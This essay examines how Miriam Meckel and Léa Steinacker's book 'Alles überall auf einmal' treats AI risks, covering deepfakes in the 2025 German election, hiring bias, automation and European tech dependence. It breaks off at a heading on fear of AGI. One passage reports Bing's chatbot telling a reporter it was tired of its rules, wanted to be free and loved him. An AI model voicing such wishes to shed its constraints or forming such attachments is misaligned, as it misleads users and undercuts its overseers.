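# How the book "Alles überall auf einmal" by Miriam Meckel and Léa Steinacker treats the risks of AI

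## The book, its authors and its view of AI as a tool

*Alles überall auf einmal*, by Miriam Meckel and Léa Steinacker, is a German non-fiction book that introduces general readers to artificial intelligence (AI). Rowohlt published it in February 2024, a little over a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The title means "everything everywhere all at once" and comes from the 2022 film of that name, whose heroine discovers that she has many parallel lives. Meckel and Steinacker apply this idea to AI, which they think could bring prosperity and relief from work, or a "twilight of democracy" and dehumanisation. They think people are deciding the direction now.

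The book is mainly about generative AI, AI that produces text, images, sound or video. The authors' usual example is ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. By their figures, ChatGPT had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months. They call this the "iPhone moment" of AI, when a specialists' technology reached everyone. They class AI as a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity or the internet, it changes most parts of an economy and society. This helps to explain why they look for harm in so many places, from job markets to elections.

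### The authors

Meckel is a professor of communication management at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. She has run the business weekly *Wirtschaftswoche* as editor-in-chief and served in the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, where as state secretary she dealt with media policy and international affairs. In 2010 she had a bestseller with *Brief an mein Leben* ("Letter to my life"). Steinacker, a social scientist, is also an entrepreneur. After degrees from Princeton and Harvard, she wrote her doctoral thesis at St. Gallen on the social effects of AI. She has written for *Wirtschaftswoche*. In 2018 they founded ada Learning, a training company, with Meckel as chief executive.

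Meckel and Steinacker's company sells training in AI and other skills for the future, so they stand to gain from the remedy they put first, which is that far more people should learn about AI. The advice may still be good despite this interest.

Meckel and Steinacker write as "we" from the first page, and the table of contents lists no chapter under either name. Readers therefore can't credit a passage to Steinacker alone, even where the topic is close to her doctorate.

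### Editions and reception

Rowohlt published the 400-page hardcover on 13 February 2024, according to its foreign-rights page for Meckel and Steinacker's *Everywhere All at Once* (2024), the publisher's first translation of the title. The page also lists 30,000 copies sold and the sale of the Korean rights to Hanbit Biz. The paperback, Meckel and Steinacker's *Alles überall auf einmal* (2025), followed on 17 June 2025 with 416 pages and a new preface on recent developments in AI. There is also an English edition, Meckel and Steinacker's *Everything Everywhere All At Once*. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) hosts a sample with the table of contents and the prologue. The sample has the hardcover's page numbering and no imprint or series number from the agency, so it doesn't show that the agency issued its own edition.

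Rowohlt's longer sample contains the prologue, chapter 1 and part of chapter 2, and quotations from those parts come directly from the book. Evidence for the later chapters comes from reviews, extracts and interviews, each identified where used.

Most reviewers liked the book. The blurb of the English edition quotes Daniel Haas, who wrote in the weekly *Die Zeit* in March 2024 that the book "enlightens" and doesn't romanticise or preach, and Vera Linss of the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur, who called it a strong foundation for understanding AI and helping to shape it. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they show little more than that the reviews contained some praise. Nina Trippel's *Alles überall auf einmal*, a short notice for the site Cee Cee, praises the focus on opportunities as a change from "typical German angst". NEXT Conference's review, *Will AI change everything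 everywhere all at once?* (2024), approves of the fact that Meckel and Steinacker subscribe to none of the current doom theories, and considers it helpful that both are social scientists.

Hans-Dieter Kübler, in the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft* (2024), was much harsher. He granted that Meckel and Steinacker had gathered a wide range of studies and presented them clearly, and he thought the book was adequate as a first introduction. But he found their sources mostly journalistic and their account of how the systems work thin. He thought the book lacked any real treatment of the companies behind AI, their interests and their business models, and he judged the result largely "declamatory and abstract". He also guessed that the book would probably not become a bestseller, but Rowohlt now sells the paperback as a *Spiegel* bestseller.

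### Where the book deals with risk

Six of the book's thirteen numbered chapters are mainly about a risk or a response to risk. The page counts below run from the start of one chapter to the start of the next.

| Chapter | Title in English | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The 15-hour week at last? The automation of the labour market | 23 |
| 7 | Deepfakes and disinformation: the end of truth? | 37 |
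| 8 | (Un)democratic dystopias: what will become of politics? | 28 |
| 9 | The ethical hall of mirrors: when AI imitates values | 34 |
| 12 | We hold the strings: approaches to regulating AI | 22 |
| 13 | Off to the next universe: two scenarios and a glimmer of hope | 23 |

Together these chapters fill 167 of the 360 pages from prologue to epilogue, a little under half. Chapter 7 is the longest of them. In the whole book, only the technical chapter 3, on how neural networks achieved their breakthrough, is longer, by one page. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, and disinformation is false information spread to deceive.

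The count is rough because risk also comes up in other chapters. Chapter 3 covers surveillance programs and face recognition, according to Kübler's summary, and in chapter 6 Meckel and Steinacker worry about language models running out of human text and training on their own output. Still, the layout gives a fair idea of their priorities. They give the most space to harms that were already visible in 2023, and no chapter title mentions human extinction or machines escaping control.

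### From word prediction to a tool

The book's central argument starts from how a language model works. Meckel and Steinacker explain that ChatGPT uses the texts in its training data to compute which word will probably come next. If people have written "I like drinking coffee with milk" millions of times on the internet, then "milk" gets a high probability after "I like drinking coffee with". Meckel and Steinacker mostly blame bad answers on missing or poor data.

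Meckel and Steinacker test the models with a calculation of their own. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Based on these figures, they imagine an office tower with 96 floors and 100 people on each, and ask how long the 9,600 workers would need to answer 175 billion questions at one minute per question. GPT-3.5 gave the absurd answer of 0.0264 weeks. GPT-4 came to just under 35 years. A later version of GPT-4 assumed eight-hour days and 250 working days a year, and arrived at about 152 years. Meckel and Steinacker conclude that the models have no intuition, no consistency and no real ability to calculate, and that they give usable results only when their training data contains the necessary information.

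The example doesn't support that conclusion very well. Thirty-five years is the right answer if the staff work around the clock, and 152 is right if they keep office hours, so both versions of GPT-4 did the arithmetic correctly but made different assumptions. The authors made up the puzzle themselves, so its solution is very unlikely to have been in the training data, though many similar sums may well have been. The three answers show quick improvement from one model to the next. The conclusion that language models can't really calculate was based on the systems of 2023 and no longer holds.

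Meckel and Steinacker call language models "imitation machines" (*Imitationsmaschinen*) because they reproduce human speech and behaviour from data without understanding it. Their best example is the conversation that Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, had with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. After hours of dialogue, the chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules, wanted to be free and alive, and loved him. Meckel and Steinacker see no hidden self in this, since a model trained on enough chat from forums such as Reddit will sometimes write like a person on Reddit. ChatGPT gives a decent definition of love when asked, but for ChatGPT, they write, love is "an estimate of word probabilities".

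Imitation without understanding can still change people's lives, and Meckel and Steinacker draw on Alan Turing to discuss it. In 1950 the British mathematician proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. He expected that in about fifty years the average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Meckel and Steinacker overstate this slightly when they summarise it as people no longer being able to tell computers from themselves. They conclude that if nobody can tell whether a person or a program made a text or a picture, the machine's creative power is real for the people who encounter it. Much of what they later write about deception depends on this point, because a forged video can do damage whether or not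 the program behind it understands anything.

Near the end of chapter 1, Meckel and Steinacker state their thesis that the point must always be to use AI to support people, strengthen them and make them better. They would have preferred names such as "augmented intelligence" or "machine usefulness", and they say people should treat the technology "as what it is – a tool". Later in the book, NEXT Conference reports, they suggest "data-driven human amplifiers", partly because that name makes clear who is in control. In chapter 2 they find an early version of this view in Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine would only carry out what people ordered it to do. They take from her the lesson that people set the rules, and then ask whether this is still true today.

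The book's thesis about AI as a tool contains two claims. The first is that people ought to use AI in ways that help human beings, and few would object to that. The second is that AI is in fact a tool, so its effects depend on human choices. The second claim doesn't follow from the book's account of imitation, because a system can lack all understanding and still do things that neither its makers nor its users chose. The Bing conversation is a mild example. Some of the book's own wording also weakens the claim. In the prologue, Meckel and Steinacker expect language models to design other machines and to have purposes beyond serving people. At the end of chapter 1, they ask what being human will mean once AI systems have long been cognitively superior, which is hard to reconcile with describing those systems as tools that can't do arithmetic.

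Rowohlt changed its advertising on this point. In the hardcover's blurb, it told readers that they need not fear being done away with as humans, because everything AI does goes back to how people deal with it. The paperback's blurb keeps the reassurance but drops the reason. This is weak evidence about what Meckel and Steinacker think, since blurbs are sales copy and somebody may simply have wanted a shorter one. But the missing clause summed up the tool thesis, and how well that thesis fits later AI systems is the point most open to dispute.

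### The harms of ignorance, and education as the first remedy

In the prologue Meckel and Steinacker attach a condition to their warning. *If* knowledge about AI stays within a few elite circles, they write, many people will be vulnerable to its risks, and they go on to list what would happen:

- People would no longer know who or what is making decisions for them.
- They would lose themselves in mind-numbing distractions and "fake news".
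- Society would sink further into inequality, with statistics as the "fig leaf" for shutting out groups that are already at a disadvantage.
- People would hand over to the machines "and their operators" the freedom to shape their own lives.

Meckel and Steinacker then write, "We want to prevent that." Since they trace the whole list to a lack of knowledge, spreading knowledge is the natural first remedy, and they offer the book as part of it, a guide rail for beginners. In Chapter 1, they argue that working well with AI takes practice, at least a rough idea of what the systems do, and a sense of which jobs they suit. Their view of AI as a tool supports this, because if results depend on how people use a tool, people need to learn to use it.

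Knowledge about AI helps against some harms more than others. Someone who knows that a program can invent a photograph has a reason to check one before passing it on. But a job applicant rejected by an automated system may know all about skewed training data and still not have the job, and the people who could change that are the employer, the software maker or a regulator. Chapter 1 describes another harm that German readers cannot fix by learning how ChatGPT works. It cites an investigation by *Time* magazine, which found that OpenAI used Kenyan workers, at two dollars an hour, to remove violent, sexist and racist material.

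Kübler's main complaint is similar. He objects to the constant "we" who must learn, weigh up and set the course, because most of the people it addresses will never write an algorithm, build a device or bring one to market, and may not even be able to use the systems with much awareness. He would rather direct these demands at the technology companies, which decide far more. He also notes that, late in the book, Meckel and Steinacker quote AI enthusiasts who call "us" the apex predators, and themselves ask who this "we" is supposed to be.

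A more generous reading of the call for education is that a public that understands AI can demand rules for it, even if no single reader can fix a hiring program. Chapter 1 gives this reading some support, because Meckel and Steinacker ask there how people can keep a say in when, where and how anyone uses AI. They do want such rules. According to NEXT Conference, they end the chapter on regulation with a plea to deal with immediate risks, including discrimination, data protection and liability.

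## Deepfakes, disinformation and democratic politics

Meckel and Steinacker devote chapters 7 and 8 to deepfakes, disinformation and the future of politics, but they set out their basic worry in the prologue and chapter 1. Meckel and Steinacker (2021) had already written about deepfakes and synthetic media in the journal *Morals + Machines* more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

The steps of the worry are scattered over several passages, and the authors don't join them into one argument. In order, they run from cheap content to a political struggle:

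1. Generative AI will set off a "tsunami" of content and throw networked communication into disorder.
2. People often have almost no chance of knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Mistakes sometimes give the machine away. So does too much skill, as when a program turns out a poem in the style of Heinrich Heine within seconds.
3. People's ability to tell truth from forgery will change, and so will their chance of relying on a broad social consensus when they do it.
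4. AI systems may comb through the facts and emotions of public debate and give an accurate picture of society at every moment. Politics could then slide further into a fight for supremacy over the signals that those systems evaluate.

The inference to the third step is the weakest. Large numbers of trivial videos don't make people doubt the evening news, and agreement about facts depends heavily on whom people trust, which generative AI affects only in part.

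The fourth step is the least familiar. Somebody can distort an automated picture of public opinion without deceiving any voters, by posting thousands of comments that a program then counts as the views of citizens. This does harm only if a government, party or newsroom trusts the picture, and outsiders would struggle to notice the harm. Andreas Jungherr similarly said in an interview with ZVKI, a German centre for trustworthy AI, that it is hard to see from outside how much influence AI systems have in social networks and search engines.

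### Not knowing the author and believing a falsehood

For the second step, Meckel and Steinacker draw on Turing's imitation game to argue that a machine's creative power is real for people who can't tell its work from a person's. In chapter 1 they reach this argument through Descartes and the old philosophical debate over whether anyone can know what is real. In chapter 2 they return to it through Ada Lovelace's objection that a calculating machine can't originate anything. In their paraphrase, Turing replied by asking what the difference is if a machine can make people believe that its work is original. They sum up the argument as "perception creates reality".

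For art the argument works quite well. If a poem makes a reader cry, the tears are real whoever or whatever wrote it.

The claim that perception creates reality fits badly with a worry about forgery, because not knowing who made a text is different from believing something false. A program can write a correct train timetable, and people printed lies for centuries before such programs existed. A forged video of a minister taking a bribe does harm because the minister took no bribe, and viewers' perception doesn't change that. If perception really created reality, a good enough forgery would make the bribe real, and the video would no longer be a forgery. Meckel and Steinacker can't mean this, since they count the ability to separate truth from forgery among the things at stake. The sensible reading is that a convincing imitation has real effects, which is enough for their case.

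Authorship does bear on truth in two situations. The first is a recording. A photograph counts as evidence because a camera was there, so a viewer who can't tell whether a camera or a program produced it has lost the main reason for believing it. In *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, the communication researchers Kruschinski and Votta (2026) describe a further effect, the "liar's dividend": once the public knows that any image could be fake, politicians can dismiss genuine photos and videos as AI-generated.

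The other situation is when comments are counted to gauge public opinion. A thousand comments are some evidence of public opinion if a thousand people wrote them, but almost none if one program did. Being unable to tell people from machines is harmful here even if every comment is true. The Turing argument therefore supports the fear about political signals better than it supports the fear about forged videos.

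### More representative politics and "safe harbours"

The prologue also has a hopeful version of the same development. Meckel and Steinacker ask what would happen if AI made political systems represent the convictions and wishes of all people, as they were once supposed to. An accurate picture of public debate might allow a more nuanced conversation. They compare the possibilities to the Grand Canyon, where people can fall in or stand at the edge and enjoy the view.

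The hope and the fear both depend on a program that uses public discussion to estimate what society wants. Such a program can only use what people post, and many people post nothing about politics. It also gives more weight to whoever writes most, including whoever runs the most automated accounts, whereas an election counts each voter once. AI could still help to summarise responses to a consultation whose organisers know who is taking part. This use is more modest than continuously tracking what society wants, but it is much harder to rig.

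Meckel and Steinacker want people to build "new safe harbours" of meaning and understanding against the flood. In the prologue, they don't say who should build them or how. News organisations that check recordings would fit the description, as would a reliable system of labels for AI-made pictures. Germany more or less tried out labels in the February 2025 federal election.

### Synthetic images in the 2025 German election

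Kruschinski and Votta collected every unpaid post that more than 5,000 party accounts published on Facebook and Instagram in the four weeks before the vote. The accounts belonged to 37 parties, including their local branches and individual candidates. A commercial detection program, Sightengine, scored each picture or video still from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that AI had produced it. Trained coders then examined everything that scored 0.1 or more, using the picture itself, captions, comments and image searches. They confirmed AI visuals in 945 of 68,994 posts, or 1.4 per cent.

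| Party group | Posts | Posts with AI visuals | Share of those with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) | 7,146 | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Other major parties | 59,872 | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Minor parties | 1,976 | 9.2% | 4.4% |

The AfD, a far-right party, published more than half of all AI posts. Small parties from different political camps also used AI visuals often. The Partei des Fortschritts ("party of progress") used them in 56 per cent of its posts, and the neo-Nazi party Die Heimat in 52 per cent. Several established parties had signed a voluntary fairness agreement that committed them to labelling AI content, yet nearly two-thirds of the AI posts from major parties other than the AfD carried no label.

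In a narrower study of the same campaign, *A new face of political advertising?*, Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) examined 1,868 images posted over six weeks on the Instagram accounts of seven parties and their youth organisations. They classed 68 as AI-generated, a little under 4 per cent. None of the 68 had a label. About half of the AfD's images were synthetic, far above the 7 per cent in the larger study. The most likely reason is that Kruschinski and Votta included thousands of local and candidate accounts, which seem to have used AI much less than the national party.

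The two teams disagree about whether software can find such images. Geise and colleagues ran the images their coders suspected through Sightengine, and the median score was 0.02, which means "almost certainly not AI". A filter set at 0.1 would have excluded more than half of them before anyone looked at them. In Kruschinski and Votta's test, the same setting missed only about 18 per cent. Kruschinski and Votta call their total a lower bound, and it may be a rather low one, but even double the number would leave AI visuals in under 3 per cent of posts. The disagreement also supports the book's second step, because if trained coders and specialised software couldn't agree on which campaign pictures were made with AI, an ordinary voter scrolling past them had little hope of telling.

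Most of the pictures did not show a known politician doing or saying something invented, the kind of forgery people usually fear. Kruschinski and Votta found that 70 per cent looked photorealistic and that the most common figures in them were ordinary citizens. Almost half of the images in the Geise study were symbols or visual metaphors, and only four of the 68 were portraits of a single politician. EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes typical AfD examples from soon after the attack on the Magdeburg Christmas market in December 2024, which contrast threatening, dark-skinned men with an innocent blond child among Christmas lights.

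A fact-checker can't do much with such a picture, because it shows no real person or particular event. The party also states the picture's message, that migrants endanger Germany, in words. The think tank DGAP found a similar pattern in the European and state elections of 2024. It identified 37 cases involving AI in 4,140 news articles and concluded that parties used AI mainly to strengthen their own narrative, and less to discredit opponents. Meckel and Steinacker's distinction between truth and forgery applies to the faked speech, but less well to an invented illustration of something the viewer already fears.

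### After the election: more video

The German figures come from February 2025, shortly before better tools arrived, and neither election study covered TikTok. An article from GMK (2026), a German association for media education, calls the release of Google's video generator Veo 3 in mid-2025 the moment the dam burst. Platforms filled up with "AI slop", and deepfakes spread on TikTok, including fake advertisements with well-known doctors and invented quotations from politicians. According to the article, TikTok often refused to act on user reports, and many videos disappeared only after journalists investigated or somebody won in court. The article gives examples but no count. Still, the flood of content that Meckel and Steinacker predicted has plainly come.

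### Whether it changes beliefs or votes

Counting AI posts doesn't show whether they changed anybody's mind, and there is little evidence on that question. Geise and colleagues say they didn't study effects on voters. Kruschinski and Votta measured likes, comments and shares, and found that AI posts drew about 34 per cent more of them than other posts. They warn that AI may not be the cause, because campaigns may put AI pictures into posts that would have done well anyway, such as those on emotional subjects. Which party posted mattered far more than whether it used AI. Far-right parties drew roughly seven times as many reactions as centre-left ones, though that estimate is very uncertain. Likes from people who already support the AfD are also weak evidence of persuasion.

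Kruschinski and Votta conclude that concerns about AI disrupting democracy "may be overstated", and that who uses synthetic content, and how openly, is more worrying. Their results support part of this, since small parties gained no special advantage from AI and the larger parties kept their lead in followers and attention. But a study of posts can't show that voters' beliefs stayed the same. The wider argument is also unsettled. In the Institut für Demokratie und Zivilgesellschaft's *Demokratiegefährdung online* (2025), Franziska Martini and Wyn Brodersen review ten years of research into disinformation as a danger to democracy and call it a contested field in their title.

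The civic education agency bpb, which is itself worried about deepfakes, says in a background paper that people are especially ready to believe a deepfake when it matches what they already think. This is one good reason to doubt that deepfakes have large effects, since most would then convert few opponents. They may still harden the views of people who agree with them, and bpb expects the resulting polarisation to make democratic decisions harder. That damage would be slower than a stolen election, and closer to the lost consensus that Meckel and Steinacker describe in chapter 1.

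There is also experimental evidence against the doubters. Kruschinski and Votta cite a 2025 experiment by Viorela Dan, which found "noxious effects" from deepfakes and also found that journalistic fact checks can reduce them. This is about the best support there is for the idea of safe harbours, because it suggests that having a trusted place to check a video helps. Such harbours are scarcer in local and regional politics. Newsrooms across the country would quickly check a forged video of a chancellor, but bpb warns that politicians at those lower levels have far fewer people around them who could detect a fake and correct it.

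## Discrimination, jobs and the power of technology companies

A forged video can mislead anyone, but discrimination, automation and market power benefit some people while harming others. A program that screens job applications saves the employer time even when it treats some applicants unfairly, and a firm that needs fewer staff spends less on wages. Chapters 4, 5 and 9 cover productivity, the labour market and ethics, but Meckel and Steinacker also comment on all three subjects in the prologue and chapter 1.

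### How old decisions become statistics

Meckel and Steinacker use the "fig leaf" of statistics as an image for algorithmic bias, which occurs when the output of an automated system systematically disadvantages a group. In a 2024 text for the Swiss Federal Commission for Women's Issues (EKF), Bianca Prietl explains how such systems learn. An algorithm searches a very large dataset for patterns, such as which applications succeeded in the past, and derives rules from them. Training aims to make the algorithm draw the distinctions in the data reliably by itself, but it doesn't check whether those distinctions were fair.

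In an example with invented numbers, an engineering firm trains a program on its records of 500 well-qualified applicants, 400 men and 100 women. Its recruiters had hired half of the men and a fifth of the women. The firm deletes gender from the records, but the CVs still show career breaks, which 80 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men had taken. The recruiters had ignored the breaks.

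| Past applicants | With a career break | Of these, hired | Without a break | Of these, hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Men | 20 | 10 | 380 | 190 |
| All | 100 | 26 (26%) | 400 | 194 (48.5%) |

The program therefore gives applicants with a career break a score of 26 per cent and everyone else 48.5 per cent. Another 100 men and 100 women apply, all well qualified, with career breaks as common as before. The firm interviews everyone who scores above 40 per cent, which means 95 of the men and 20 of the women. This favours men by almost 5 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 when the recruiters decided, because a fixed cut-off turns a moderate difference in scores into a yes or a no.

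Statistics can provide cover for discrimination. The firm can truthfully say that it applies one rule to everybody and that the program isn't given anyone's gender. The scores also match the records, since the firm hired 26 per cent of the applicants with a break.

Meckel and Steinacker usually blame missing or poor training data, but that doesn't quite fit this example. The firm's records are complete and accurate, and the problem is the decisions they record. Adding more women to the data wouldn't help either. If the data included 400 women whom the recruiters had treated the same way, the score for applicants with a career break would fall to about 22 per cent.

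Amazon built recruiting software with this kind of fault. According to ellexx's *Wenn Algorithmen rekrutieren*, the program filtered out women. Amazon abandoned it, and the case made headlines in 2018. Discrimination can also start before anyone applies. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch placed Facebook advertisements linking to vacancies for lorry drivers and childcare workers, and Facebook's algorithm did not show women the lorry-driving jobs. A woman who never sees an advertisement has no rejection to complain about, even if she knows a lot about AI.

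Unlike the program in the example, language models that rank CVs have usually learned from enormous amounts of human writing, not from the employer's own decisions. Angela Müller, also writing for EKF, points out that the data behind AI systems contain injustices and stereotypes too. In the title of chapter 9, Meckel and Steinacker call AI ethics a "hall of mirrors" in which AI imitates values. The image suits both kinds of system, because a firm's program reflects the firm's old preferences and a language model reflects those of a great many writers.

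Leaving the final decision to a person helps less than one might expect, because people trust automated recommendations too much, a tendency Müller describes as automation bias. If the system shows recruiters green or red, most will decide accordingly, so a system meant only to make a forecast ends up making the decision.

Human recruiters discriminate too, and in the example the discrimination began with them. Software is easier to test, because an auditor can submit the same CV thousands of times under men's and women's names and count the results, which nobody could do with a recruiter. But the employer or the software maker has to allow the test, and somebody has to act on the findings.

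### Steinacker's "Code Capital"

Steinacker had worked out a broader account of such systems two years before the book. In her doctoral thesis, Steinacker (2022), in *Code Capital*, criticised existing assessments of AI for concentrating on the technology and neglecting its social setting. She proposed examining each system along four dimensions, whose initials spell CODE:

- Conception covers the people who promote a system, the story they tell about it and the returns that investors expect.
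- Operations covers the model, the user interface and the device.
- Data covers how developers collect and prepare the data, and the ethical concerns this raises.
- Environment covers how people receive the system and what the law allows.

In the hiring example, the old records belong under data and the 40 per cent cut-off under operations. The firm's wish to save time belongs under conception, and the recruiters' trust in the scores under environment. Dividing the problem this way reveals fixes that an engineer looking only at the data would miss. For instance, the firm could lower the cut-off to 25 per cent and interview all 200 applicants, but it would lose most of the time it hoped to save, so the obstacle is partly commercial.

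Steinacker tried the framework on two systems. FacesOfTheRiot was a website that showed faces from footage of the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, and VocallyYours was a text-to-speech system still in its design phase. She concluded from the first that even thoughtful aims can lead to unwanted results, and from the second that developers need to plan for misuse such as identity fraud. For both, she called for diverse training data. That is good advice when a system fails because its training data includes too few faces or voices from some group, but it wouldn't fix the hiring program. The two case studies show that the framework is usable, but they can't show that it predicts harm better than rival frameworks do.

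The facial-recognition case drew on a survey in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Facial Recognition*, Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020) began by observing that some people find the technology useful while others feel threatened when public authorities use it. In the thesis, Steinacker concluded that social and cultural conditions shape how far people accept it. But acceptance is a poor guide to discrimination, because a majority whose faces the cameras recognise reliably may be content with a system that keeps misidentifying members of a minority.

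Steinacker uses the word "capital" in her thesis title seriously. She places AI in a line of research on historical forms of capital and discusses whether it can accumulate, reproduce and convert into other forms. She also devotes sections to the surveillance of others, to funding and to business models. Kübler's complaint that the book hardly deals with the companies behind AI and their interests is therefore rather surprising, because Steinacker had already made room for those questions in her thesis.

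### Tasks, jobs and working hours

Meckel and Steinacker are more hopeful about work. In the prologue they imagine an AI assistant that organises people's days so well that they have time to play the trombone again, perfect their sourdough or help a local charity. In chapter 1 they expect the labour market to change radically, and they think tools like ChatGPT might lift productivity after decades of stagnation. They make all this conditional on people remaining a central part of the value chain and having the main say over their own future, with AI as a "co-pilot".

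Meckel and Steinacker ask in the title of chapter 5 whether the 15-hour week has come at last. The figure comes from John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work about that much within a century. To cut their week from 40 hours to 15 without producing less, workers would have to produce about 2.7 times as much per hour. This would take 66 years if productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year, and 33 years at 3 per cent. Workers would also have to take the whole gain as free time rather than higher pay.

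Even a large gain in productivity doesn't automatically lead to shorter hours. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of each person's work in a team of five. The employer could give everyone a four-day week on the same pay, keep four people on full time and do without the fifth, or keep all five and sell more. The outcome depends on demand for the product and on who has more bargaining power. In chapter 1, Meckel and Steinacker ask how all groups and social classes can share in the opportunities, which is the right question to ask about this example.

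The book also quotes a 2015 study. According to NEXT Conference, the study predicted that machines would take over more "repetitive and laborious tasks" but concluded that they were "no closer to eliminating the need for human labour" than at any time in 150 years. NEXT Conference's reviewer still agreed in 2024. His argument is roughly that whatever machines can do becomes cheap and plentiful, so value moves to what they can't do, and people find new things to make.

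The study is a weak guide to generative AI. Its authors were thinking of repetitive and laborious work, and they wrote seven years before ChatGPT. Programs now write reports and software, which is some of the work that people displaced by earlier machines could move into. The 150-year record still has some value, because many confident predictions of mass unemployment failed in that time. But it describes machines that left most mental work to people, and the reviewer's argument depends on there being plenty of valuable work that machines can't do.

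Chapter 2 contains a better historical example than the study, though Meckel and Steinacker use it for another purpose. In the early twentieth century "computer" was a job title, mostly for women with mathematical training, some of whom calculated trajectories for the armed forces during the Second World War. In 1946 six of the best became programmers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Machines then took over the calculations, and soon "computer" came to mean the machine. An optimist can point to the six programmers, whose new occupation grew enormously, but it mattered a good deal to the other human computers whether they could become programmers too.

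NEXT Conference's reviewer expects AI to automate at least some parts of almost every job. Even partial automation can reduce the number of jobs without dismissals. An employer with a team of five can wait until someone leaves and not fill the vacancy, and the statistics will not count anyone as replaced by AI. If many employers did this, people looking for a first job would suffer most. It would also weaken the case for training as a remedy, because beginners learn much of what they know at work.

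Meckel and Steinacker also see a psychological side to the risks of AI. In chapter 1 they want readers to free themselves from their "narcissistic injury", frustration and ignorance. NEXT Conference's reviewer traces the idea of this injury to Sigmund Freud and the philosopher Gerhard Vollmer. Freud wrote in 1917 about scientific discoveries that had wounded humanity's self-image. Vollmer counted ten such wounds in 1994, including machines that match or surpass human intellect. The reviewer argues that people define themselves partly by their work and partly by belonging to a unique species, and that AI threatens both.

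This helps explain why a 15-hour week might not make everyone happy. It describes less convincingly what worries people about their jobs. A translator who loses half of her commissions may well feel hurt, but she also loses half of her income, and a healthier self-image would not replace it.

### The machines "and their operators"

The prologue warns about handing over personal freedom to the machines "and their operators". The mention of operators matters because if AI is a tool that understands nothing, as Meckel and Steinacker hold, then it is the company running it that has a use for people's freedom. An operator decides what the assistant recommends first, what it refuses to do and what it records, and most users keep the default settings.

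The same product therefore appears in both the hopeful and the fearful parts of the prologue. An assistant that organises the day perfectly must choose which messages can wait and which shop to order from. Meckel and Steinacker ask what will become of free will and personal responsibility once AI shapes people's decisions more than they do themselves. In chapter 2 they ask how people can avoid becoming "the tools of our tools". People give up control in small steps that each save them some trouble, so it is hard to say when a well-informed user should stop.

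Corporate power also affects the Kenyan workers who filtered violent and abusive material for OpenAI. Meckel and Steinacker mention them while retelling David H. Keller's 1931 science-fiction story, in which a rich man advertises for 500 graduates to read a book a day for five years, at 50,000 dollars each, and then has their brains removed to build a library. They call the work behind the chatbots "human drudgery" and jokingly ask whether these jobs were also advertised in *The New York Times*. At two dollars an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a worker in Kenya would earn 20,000 dollars in five years, which is 40 percent of what Keller's graduates were promised, even without adjusting for inflation since 1931.

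These workers are also a problem for the book's main condition about work, that people must be a central part of the value chain. OpenAI needed them to make its product fit for sale, so they met this condition. They still earned only about two dollars an hour, presumably because the company could find others to do the same work. Being needed protects people only if they are hard to replace or can bargain together. Meckel and Steinacker's second demand, that people should decide about their own future, comes closer to what the Kenyan workers lacked, but in the prologue they don't say how anyone would get that power.

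### European dependence and the limits of education

The three language models that Meckel and Steinacker name in the prologue, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, all came from American companies. European concern about relying on foreign companies has grown since the book came out. The taz article *Europas digitale Abhängigkeit wächst* (2026) reports on a study that found Europe's dependence is increasing and that it can barely do without foreign providers of operating systems, search engines and cloud services. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Hennig (2026) calls the dependence on the United States dangerous and wants European AI strategy to aim for technical sovereignty.

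Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, spoke in June 2026 about dependence on "a handful of private actors" for technologies that influence the economy, access to information and public debate. According to MLex (2026), she called this a matter of democracy and sovereignty as well as competition. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to block access, which drew attention to how far Europe can choose its own technology. If a foreign government can have a service switched off, European customers risk losing it however skilfully they use it.

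Education, the book's main remedy, can limit corporate power to some extent. People who understand chatbots can compare them and change provider, and a company that knows what it needs will sign a better contract. Both depend on having other providers to choose from. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2025 into whether Meta was restricting rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, according to Digital Watch's *EU competition regulators expand scrutiny across the entire AI ecosystem*. Meta then offered to allow rivals on WhatsApp for a fee, and the regulators are assessing the offer. A WhatsApp user may know that another assistant is better and still be unable to use it there.

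Further down the supply chain, users have no choice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can't pick the chips that produce the answer, and hardly anyone knows which ones do. Regulators are also examining training data, cloud services and energy, and the infrastructure layer that the chipmaker Nvidia dominates. Public investment could create alternatives at this level. The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 contains plans for AI, chips, cloud infrastructure and open-source software. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* welcomes the package but predicts that it will fall short unless the EU does as much to curb market concentration.

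Some kinds of education may even make the dependence worse. A course that teaches a thousand employees to work faster with ChatGPT may be excellent for them and their employer, but the habits they form also make it more expensive to switch from OpenAI to another provider later. A course on comparing providers, moving data between them and negotiating contracts would do more to limit the operators' power. Meckel and Steinacker's call for people to understand AI covers both kinds of course, but their advice in chapter 1 is mainly about using the systems well.

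## Human extinction, calls for a pause and regulation

Competition law, public investment and better training all depend on someone controlling the AI system, even if that someone is a company in California. Some people fear that one day nobody will control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. Meckel and Steinacker present this fear in one paragraph of chapter 1 and don't say there whether they share it.

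### The fear of AGI in chapter 1

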